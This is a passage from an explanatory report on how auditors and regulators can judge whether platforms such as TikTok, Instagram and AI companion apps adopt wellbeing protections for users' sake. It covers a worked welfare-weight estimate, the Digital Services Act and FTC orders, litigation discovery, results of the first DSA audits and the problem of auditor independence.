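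However, one of the measures TikTok listed in the new category was its default 60-minute time limit for minors, which dated from March 2023, almost a year before the proceedings. The investigation may explain why TikTok began to report on the problem, but not why it introduced the limit. The motive could still have been legal, because the EU had adopted the Act in 2022 and TikTok could anticipate its requirements.

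If the dates don't settle it, the auditor can check whether the firm offers the same protection in countries that don't require it. TikTok declined to tell Stokel-Walker whether European action would lead to further differences between its versions. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, said the deal handing TikTok's American business to US investors had already ended the idea of a single TikTok. An auditor can compare separate versions, but if different people now run them, a difference in protection may be due to who runs each version rather than to the law.

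### A worked estimate

Suppose the auditor finds four proposals in a firm's records, each with a forecast in dollars per user.

| Proposal | Lifetime value | User welfare | Decision | Implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demote clickbait | +$1.00 | +$3.00 | Shipped | Any weight above −0.33 |
| Send fewer late-night notifications | −$0.10 | +$1.00 | Shipped | Above 0.10 |
| Turn break reminders on by default | −$0.50 | +$2.00 | Rejected | Below 0.25 |
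| Turn autoplay off by default | −$2.00 | +$4.00 | Rejected | Below 0.50 |

The auditor learns nothing from the clickbait decision, because it isn't a conflict case. In each of the other cases, the threshold is the loss divided by the benefit. The firm accepted a loss of 10 cents for $1 of user welfare, so its weight on user welfare is above 0.10. It refused to lose 50 cents for $2 of user welfare, so the weight is below 0.25. The autoplay decision is consistent with this range but doesn't narrow it. A decision on a proposal that cost 35 cents and produced $2 of user welfare would halve the range.

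The estimate depends heavily on the welfare figures and on how complete the records are.

| What the auditor learns | Welfare weight |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Managers believed only half of every forecast benefit | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| The firm expected good press worth 10 cents per user from the notification change | 0 to 0.25 |
| The firm also rejected a proposal at (−$0.30, +$2.00) | 0.10 to 0.15 |
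| The firm also rejected a proposal at (−$0.10, +$2.00) | No single weight fits |

If managers thought the wellbeing team exaggerated every benefit by a factor of two, the same decisions would imply twice as much concern for users. A bias that affects only some proposals is a bigger problem for the audit. If staff had inflated the benefit of the notification change and managers expected it to be worth only 25 cents, shipping it would imply a weight above 0.40, which contradicts the upper limit of 0.25 from the break reminder.

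A contradiction between decisions shows that something is missing from the analysis. In the last row of the table, rejecting the proposal implies a weight below 0.05, yet the firm shipped the notification change. At that weight, the change was worth shipping only if it brought in over 5 cents per user from some other source, such as publicity. The forecasts might also be wrong, or different managers might have made the two decisions.

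Discovering rejected protections that a firm has hidden can only lower the upper limit on its welfare weight. The firm has a reason to hide these rejections and to publicise any costly protection it ships, so an auditor who relies on what the firm volunteers will tend to overestimate that weight.

The auditor should report effect and motive separately. For the midnight pause, the auditor might report that it cut teenagers' use between midnight and 5am by 12 minutes a night, plus or minus three, and that teenagers spent four of those minutes on other apps. The auditor could be highly confident in this finding if the firm had assigned the pause at random, but still wouldn't know how the pause affected sleep. On motive, the auditor might estimate the welfare weight at between 0.10 and 0.25, with low confidence because it rests on two decisions and the firm's own forecasts. A regulator who read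 both findings might make the pause compulsory instead of trusting the firm to keep it.

### Three levels of access

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access.

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Whether a feature works, whether it is on by default and how easily users can dismiss it | How many people use it, and what it costs the firm |
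| Data and experiments | How it changes use, retention and measured harm, and roughly what it costs | What the firm expected, and which ideas it dropped without a test |
| Internal decision records | What the firm expected, what it rejected and the reasons it recorded | Whether those were the real reasons |

Anyone with a few accounts can test a product from outside, as in the farewell audit of companion apps. An auditor with data and experiments can reach a firm verdict on effect and identify which launched features were sacrifices. Estimating the welfare weight with any confidence requires decision records, which outsiders seldom get without legal powers.

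### What European law supplies

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains that these services must assess the risks arising from their design every year, including serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing. They must then adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. According to the European Commission, they must also undergo an independent audit at least once a year and respond in writing to the auditor's recommendations.

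These duties mostly concern the effects of a platform's measures. A platform can comply whatever its motive, and an auditor checking compliance does not have to find out why it chose a measure. The Commission can still find evidence of motive, because it examines internal data and documents in its own investigations, as it did with TikTok.

The yearly auditors have strong rights on paper. Platforms must give them access to all relevant data, including data about algorithms, and the auditors must analyse whether protective measures work (Holznagel, 2025, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*).

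Researchers have narrower rights. Those vetted by regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks and judge whether a platform's measures are adequate. Others, including researchers at nonprofits, can use the service's publicly accessible data. A request for data from an experiment on teenagers' night-time use would seem to fit these rules. A request for a lifetime-value forecast would be harder to justify, because the forecast is better evidence of the firm's reasons than of the risk.

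The DSA only partly covers general assistants. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and that the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. They argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission disagrees, an audit might examine how ChatGPT chooses its sources but not how it treats a user who confides in it every night.

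OpenAI will also have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment, which may help auditors better understand its incentives. These duties don't apply to companion apps with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how attached their users become.

### What the FTC asked for

The American orders of September 2025 come closer to what the procedure needs. Of the six companion apps in the farewell audit, only Character.AI belongs to a company that received an order, according to the list in Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. But the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines a companion product as generative AI that simulates human communication by offering, for example, educational or professional advice, which is broad enough to include general assistants.

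The FTC told each company to list every protective measure it had considered or tested, before and after launch, and to explain why it had rejected any of them. Protective measures include time limits and default settings, and the harms include excessive use. The companies also had to supply:

- the main metrics and thresholds they used to decide whether a version was fit to launch, and the job title of whoever approved it
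- research, including A/B tests, on what affects how often and how long people chat
- the default for each protective setting and the number of users who opted in, by age group
- documents about concerns that employees had raised

The order also required companies to give monthly revenue and profit for each product, along with daily and monthly active users. The monthly figures don't include churn, but an auditor could calculate it from subscriber numbers. If a product starts the month with 100,000 subscribers, gains 8,000 and ends with 103,000, then 5,000 have left and churn is 5%. If the company made $500,000 in profit that month from the original 100,000, the margin is $5 per subscriber and lifetime value is $5 divided by 5%, or $100. This estimate would be too low if the company had deducted the cost of developing new models from its profit.

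The detailed order may never produce a public verdict on any company. The FTC said it would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, and it doesn't appear to have published any findings from the study yet. The agency has also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate investigation of AI companies, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

### What courts can reach

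In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The public learned through litigation, not an audit, that Instagram had decided against turning on break reminders by default. Discovery can uncover casual messages that a company would not put in a report to a regulator.

But litigation is slow and reaches only the firms that somebody sues. Lawyers look for evidence that will win the case, so an auditor may see a damaging record of managers rejecting one protection but not the costly one they approved a month later. A settlement can also end the process before anyone has tested the evidence. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an American jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms and awarded $6 million. Such a verdict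 doesn't show whether a firm gives user welfare any weight, because a firm can be negligent with a welfare weight of 0.2 or of zero.

### What published audits have found

The European audits have so far revealed almost nothing about whether wellbeing features work. In the first round, published in late 2024, the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's risk assessment, its protective measures or its duties to minors. KPMG did the same for TikTok. Both were following an industry position that auditors should generally withhold judgement on matters the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence that auditors haven't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this position in the Act. It also leaves the platforms that most worry regulators without a verdict on these points.

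Where auditors did reach conclusions about risk, they mostly checked procedures. EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score each risk, but Holznagel found no clear sign that EY had questioned them. EY also declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms. EY's contract with Meta let Meta interpret ambiguous legal terms, so Meta could largely decide what counted as compliance in its own audit.

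The magazine Compact (2026) reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. But Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 audits in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that only X received a negative conclusion on assessing or reducing systemic risks. KPMG (2026) calculated that negative opinions of all kinds fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. The positive, qualified and negative shares add up to 100% in both years, so they must leave out the questions on which auditors gave no opinion. The negative share therefore falls when an auditor replaces a negative opinion with no opinion.

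The platforms' risk reports contain little that auditors can use. Isola found that the Facebook and Instagram reports had no separate analysis of compulsive use and described no concrete measures against it, such as screen-time tools, although Instagram had offered Take a Break since 2021. Meta explains in the reports that it considers effects on wellbeing under every type of risk instead of listing them separately. This structure is defensible, but it gives auditors no stated claim to test. More generally, civil society groups complain that platforms' claims often lack supporting data, according to Negreiro and Anaç.

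The risk reports are becoming easier to compare. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of them that people can search with an AI assistant across companies and years. An auditor could use it to check whether a platform has ever changed a measure it says it is constantly improving.

### If firms stop writing things down

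An audit that relies on internal records gives firms a reason not to keep them. Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026) reports that employees' messages about the edits to Instagram's 2023 presentation on teenagers mentioned "litigation risk" and avoiding "more facebook files", apparently a reference to news coverage of the documents Frances Haugen disclosed. If courts treat every rejected proposal as proof of bad faith, the safest response for firms is to stop looking for harm, which would leave users worse off.

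Some records are hard to avoid creating. A firm that runs thousands of A/B tests needs software that records which users get which version, so the experiments leave a log even if nobody writes a memo. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments, but X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, could not confirm that X had kept or even produced them. The FTC's approach is harder to evade because a company official has to swear to a written explanation of why the company rejected a measure, even if no earlier document contains one.

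If records are missing, an auditor shouldn't assume the worst, because small firms in particular may just be disorganised. In the worked example, the auditor could treat 0.25 as an upper limit and warn that the true weight might be much lower. Regulators can make it less risky for firms to keep honest records by giving them credit for harms they found and reported themselves.

### Who pays the auditor

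Under the Digital Services Act, platforms choose and pay their auditors. X's case shows why this is a problem. FTI Consulting concluded that X had not properly examined how its recommender system and other features contributed to risk. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing legal uncertainty and the chance that the Commission would disagree with them. It then hired BDO, which withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation. Some European audit rules require companies to change auditors to protect independence, so the switch isn't suspicious in itself. But Albert notes that BDO belongs to the industry group that recommends withholding such opinions, so X could expect a gentler report.

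Most of the other platforms kept their auditors, but that doesn't prove the auditors were independent. Three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and an auditor with several large clients in one industry could lose a lot of business by being stricter than its competitors.

A regulator could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a levy on platforms. If platforms continue to choose their own auditors, the regulator could fix the auditors' terms in advance so that a platform can't dismiss one after an unfavourable report, and require each new auditor to respond to its predecessor's findings. The Commission could also tell auditors to give opinions on matters it is investigating, which would remove the excuse for the largest gaps in their audits.

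### Why a firm turned an idea down

Firms reject most ideas for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of engineers or doubts about whether the idea will work. If the managers in the worked example thought break reminders had only a 50% chance of delivering the $2 benefit, the expected benefit was $1, and the rejection implies a weight below 0.50 rather than below 0.25.

An auditor should give more weight to a rejection when the firm had tested the idea and recorded its reason, as when George Volichenko, a former Instagram data scientist, testified that harm to core metrics was the obstacle. It also helps to compare how often the firm approves protections and other projects. Suppose a firm approves 40 out of 100 revenue features backed only by a small pilot study, but five out of 100 protections with similar evidence and building costs. Doubts about evidence and staff shortages should affect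 both groups, so they can't explain most of the gap.

Registering a feature's purpose before launch would avoid much of this guesswork. The firm would give the auditor a dated statement of the harm it wants to reduce, the intended users, the change it expects, its forecast for lifetime value and the loss at which it would withdraw the feature. To protect commercial secrets, the auditor could keep the statement sealed until the test ended. If TikTok had registered media coverage as a measure of success for its teenage time limit, an auditor would have known to ask about it before the launch. European regulators could add this requirement to the risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, which platforms must already carry out before they introduce any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

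A firm could still register an easy target or leave out tests with embarrassing results. To catch omissions, the auditor can draw tests of protective features at random from the experiment log and look for each one in the register. If the firm has left out 5% of these tests, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing test. This won't find ideas that managers dropped before anyone tested them, so the auditor also needs to interview the staff who proposed those ideas.
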